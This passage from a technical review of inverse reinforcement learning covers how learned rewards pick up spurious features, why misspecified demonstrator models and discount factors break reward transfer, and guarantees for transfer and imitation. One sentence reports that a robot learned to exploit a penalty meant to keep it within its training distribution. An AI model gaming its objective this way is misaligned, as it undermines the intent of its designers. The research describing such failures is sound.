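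Itch scratching is the most informative case for feature learning. A successful scratch requires touching the right spot, moving far enough from the previous point of contact, and not pressing too hard. The network received all the inputs needed to check these conditions but did not learn to combine them, even when it was made larger or trained on more data. Adding one input that indicated a successful scratch improved performance drastically. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network had learned simpler correlations involving a few variables.

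Held-out accuracy poorly predicted these problems. Some rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. EPIC could also be misleading, because it compares rewards over a chosen distribution of states and actions. By EPIC's measure, rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect preferences on the states from reward training, but further from it on the states that the trained policies visited. Penalising the policy for leaving the training distribution did not help, since the robot learned to exploit the penalty.

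The 2024 paper on reward confusion treats these failures as a form of causal confusion, in which a model relies on accidental correlations in its training data. Yang and colleagues address the same problem with a method that separates relevant from spurious factors in text.

IRL methods that learn from demonstrations have some protection against this if they let the learner act during training. If a reward made the arm spin, the learner would soon spin it much more than the demonstrators did, and the next update would lower the reward for spinning. Methods that learn from fixed recordings lack this correction, and any method loses it once training ends, because a robot that optimises a finished reward in a new environment has no demonstrations there to compare itself with. This may be one reason Finn and colleagues' pouring robot did much worse when it reused a finished reward, although their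 results do not identify the cause.

### Errors in the model of the demonstrator

Another source of error in IRL is the assumption the learner must make about how the demonstrator chooses actions. Skalse and Abate work out which mistakes in this assumption still let the learner infer a usable reward, meaning one that ranks policies in the same order as the true reward.

A learner that assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator can misjudge how noisy the demonstrator is and still rank policies correctly, because this mistake only rescales the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that any other mistake about the demonstrator can cause errors in the ranking. If the learner instead assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally, any mistake can cause such errors.

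The conditions are weaker if only the best policy has to be right. Suppose the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality, where the probability of an action increases exponentially with its ordinary value, without an entropy bonus. The inferred reward then has the correct optimal policies as long as the real demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This allows many kinds of imperfect behaviour, but not a habit that makes a worse action the most common one.

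None of these models is robust to even a slightly wrong discount factor. For example, suppose a demonstrator in the two rooms earns 100 for entering room 2 and loses 198 for each step that starts there. At γ = 0.5, the net effect is 100 − 0.5 × 198 = 1, so the demonstrator chooses room 2 73% of the time, as would someone whose only reward is 1 for entering. At γ = 0.51, the net effect is −0.98, and the demonstrator would choose room 2 only 27% of the time. A learner that had adopted the simpler reward would still predict 73%. The STARC distance between the two rewards at γ = 0.51 is 1, the maximum.

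The same cancellation limits transfer. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any behaviour the learner might observe, some rewards that fit it are as far apart as the metric allows once the discount factor changes, however slightly. A similar theorem covers changes in the dynamics.

These results describe the worst case over all possible rewards. In the example, changing the discount factor by 0.01 reversed the demonstrator's preference only because two rewards of around 100 cancelled almost exactly. If the size of such cancelling terms is limited, a small change in the discount factor causes only a small error. Hand-written features would rarely allow a cancellation this large, but a flexible network that learns its own features can represent one, and only regularisation discourages it from doing so.

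Skalse and Abate's theorems are also compatible with the positive results on identification, because those results rely on conditions that exclude most of the rewards the theorems cover. Adversarial IRL assumes that the reward depends only on the state, and Rolland and colleagues use a second environment. A guarantee of transfer therefore holds only if its conditions are met.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter too. A demonstrator who earns 0.01 for entering room 2 chooses it 50.25% of the time, and one who loses 0.01 chooses it 49.75% of the time. A tiny error in estimating these probabilities is enough to reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward has this weakness. But they note that their proof relies on rewards close to zero, where the demonstrator hardly cares what happens. The result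 is less worrying for a demonstrator with strong preferences.

### What a guarantee of transfer requires

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a robot can plan in a target environment with a reward learned from demonstrations in a source environment. The environments may differ in dynamics, discount factor and randomness of the policy. The learner has recorded transitions from both but sees no rewards in either.

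The obvious method is modular: estimate the reward from the source, then plan in the target as if that estimate were exact. Any error left over from fitting the source equations then goes straight into the target reward. Hao and colleagues propose a coupled method that solves both sets of equations at once. In a simplified notation, it looks for source values q₁ and target values q₂ that satisfy

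q₁ = log π − g + γ₁ E₁[q₁]
q₂ = r(q₁) + γ₂ E₂[V(q₂)]

where g is the normalisation's target value for each state, E₁ and E₂ average over the next step in each environment, r(q₁) is the normalised reward, and V is the soft value. In the first equation, the normalisation also determines how to average over the next action. The coupled method searches for functions that expose violations of either equation while it adjusts q₁ and q₂ to remove them.

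This helps because, if q₁ is slightly off, the first equation has a leftover error that indicates how far off the reward is. Solving the equations together uses that error to correct the target values, so small fitting errors in the source cancel to first order. Errors in the estimated dynamics of either environment are not corrected.

Hao and colleagues bound the loss from using the resulting policy. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 16 times as many transitions from both environments. It rests on four main assumptions:

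- The demonstrator is soft-optimal in the source environment.
- The reward obeys the chosen normalisation.
- The classes of functions that the method searches contain the true solutions.
- The recorded data cover the states and actions that the best target policy would visit, and for the coupled method this includes the source demonstrations.

The coverage assumption rules out the case where the laptop moves to a place it never occupied in the demonstrations. The normalisation matters just as much, because the guarantee applies to the normalised reward, not the demonstrator's reward. In the two-room example, if staying put is assigned zero reward, the coupled method would converge to the wrong reward in the last row of the first table, even with unlimited data. Hao and colleagues say that they study what happens after someone has chosen a normalisation.

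They tested the methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations, and created the target environment by changing how patients respond. The next table shows results with 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, in the setting with the least random target policy. "Offset" is a variant that starts from the modular solution and learns a joint correction. All errors are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

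| Method | Loss from the learned policy | Error in target state values | Error in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 0.171 | 83.4 | 5.6 |
| Offset | 0.168 | 6.4 | 18.6 |
| Coupled | 0.168 | 6.7 | 4.8 |

The coupled method estimated the target values far more accurately, but its policy was only about 2% better. The variant led to an equally good policy even though its reward had nearly four times the coupled method's error. Hao and colleagues trace this to errors in the value of giving no treatment, which they used as the reference for every other reward. The reward's numerical accuracy and the policy's quality were therefore poor guides to each other here. The experiment used a small set of states and no learned features, so it tests the statistics of transfer but not feature learning.

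There is less evidence on whether features learned from demonstrators transfer. In Tran and colleagues' recommender test, sharing basis functions among users prevented most of the loss that occurred under new dynamics when each user's reward was learned separately, but they tested only one kind of change.

### The assumption that the true reward is available

Even guarantees about imitation usually assume that the learner can represent the true reward. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) keeps the assumption that the true reward belongs to a known class of candidates, but drops the assumption that the learner can copy the demonstrator's policy. For instance, a humanoid robot may be unable to jump as high as a person, and a self-driving car may not recognise hand gestures.

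Their learner looks for a policy π that does well under the least favourable candidate:

min over π of max over r of [J(π_D, r) − J(π, r)]

π_D is the demonstrator's policy, and J(π, r) is the value of π under the candidate reward r. If the true reward is among the candidates, the learner's shortfall under it is at most the largest shortfall under any candidate.

To save on exploration, the learner practises from states in the demonstrations. Some of these may be useless to it, because it cannot reach them by itself or cannot continue as the demonstrator did. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore suggest adding states from other recordings, ideally those that the best policy within the learner's abilities would visit. With unlimited demonstrations and no added states, they show that the average shortfall after n rounds of training is at most

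H ε_Π + H² ε + H √(ln|R| / n)

for tasks of H steps and |R| candidate rewards. The term ε measures how well the learner optimises its policy. The term ε_Π measures how far the learner's abilities fall short of the best possible improvement in the demonstrated states. More training reduces the other two terms but not this one. Since it enters the bound multiplied by H, and not H², small limitations do not compound over the task as they can when a learner copies actions.

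Learning the features does not ensure that the true reward is among the candidates. If the features are pre-trained and then fixed, the candidates are the linear combinations of those features, so a network that has discarded the laptop's position excludes every reward that depends on it. The learner might then match the demonstrator under every candidate and still carry coffee over the laptop. If some candidate is within δ of the true reward at every step, this error adds at most 2Hδ to the shortfall over H steps. With 100 steps and δ = 0.1, that is 20 points out of a possible 100, so a modest error in the features can make the guarantee much weaker.

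Training the features together with the reward widens the class of candidate rewards, which makes it more likely to include the true one. But a wider class also weakens the bound, because ε_Π is the worst case over all candidates and |R| is larger. Tien and colleagues' results also suggest that a network may fail to learn the right feature even when it can represent it, as with itch scratching.

### When good behaviour is enough

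One objection is that a robot doesn't need the true features as long as it behaves well. Theory supports this when the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate confirm that every reward that perfectly fits a soft-optimal demonstrator also ranks all policies correctly in that environment, so a robot could even use such a reward to improve on a noisy demonstrator. The result assumes unlimited data and a demonstrator that can reach every state.

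A learned reward can fail even when the environment stays the same if the training data covers states poorly. The dynamics did not change in Tien and colleagues' experiments, but optimising the learned reward took the robots into states that the data barely covered, where the wrong features determined their behaviour.

Whether a learned reward holds up also depends on what the robot can do. Suppose a demonstrator always carries the coffee along the short detour, but the robot's arm cannot follow that route. The robot has to choose between crossing the laptop and taking the long detour. Noisy demonstrations would help rank these two routes, but demonstrations that are always optimal show only that the short detour is best. Two rewards can therefore fit the optimal demonstrations perfectly and still disagree about which route the robot should take.

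The objection fails when the robot has to plan under new dynamics or a new discount factor, unless an additional assumption or a second environment has identified the reward. It also fails when someone reads the weights as preferences. In the last row of the first table, the learned reward is −7 for leaving room 2 and zero for staying there. This looks like a strong aversion to leaving and indifference to staying, but the true rewards are −1 for leaving and 3 for staying.

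Some preferences can still be read from such a reward. From room 1, an agent could move to room 2 at once and stay there, or wait one step and then move. The true reward gives these two-step plans discounted totals of 3.5 and 1, and the learned reward gives them 5 and 2.5, so the difference is 2.5 under both. When actions have deterministic outcomes, shaping adds the same amount to any two trajectories that share their start, end and length, so it cannot change which is better or by how much. Comparing complete trajectories like these is therefore safer than interpreting weights, as long as the discount factor stays the same and the demonstrations cover every step being compared.
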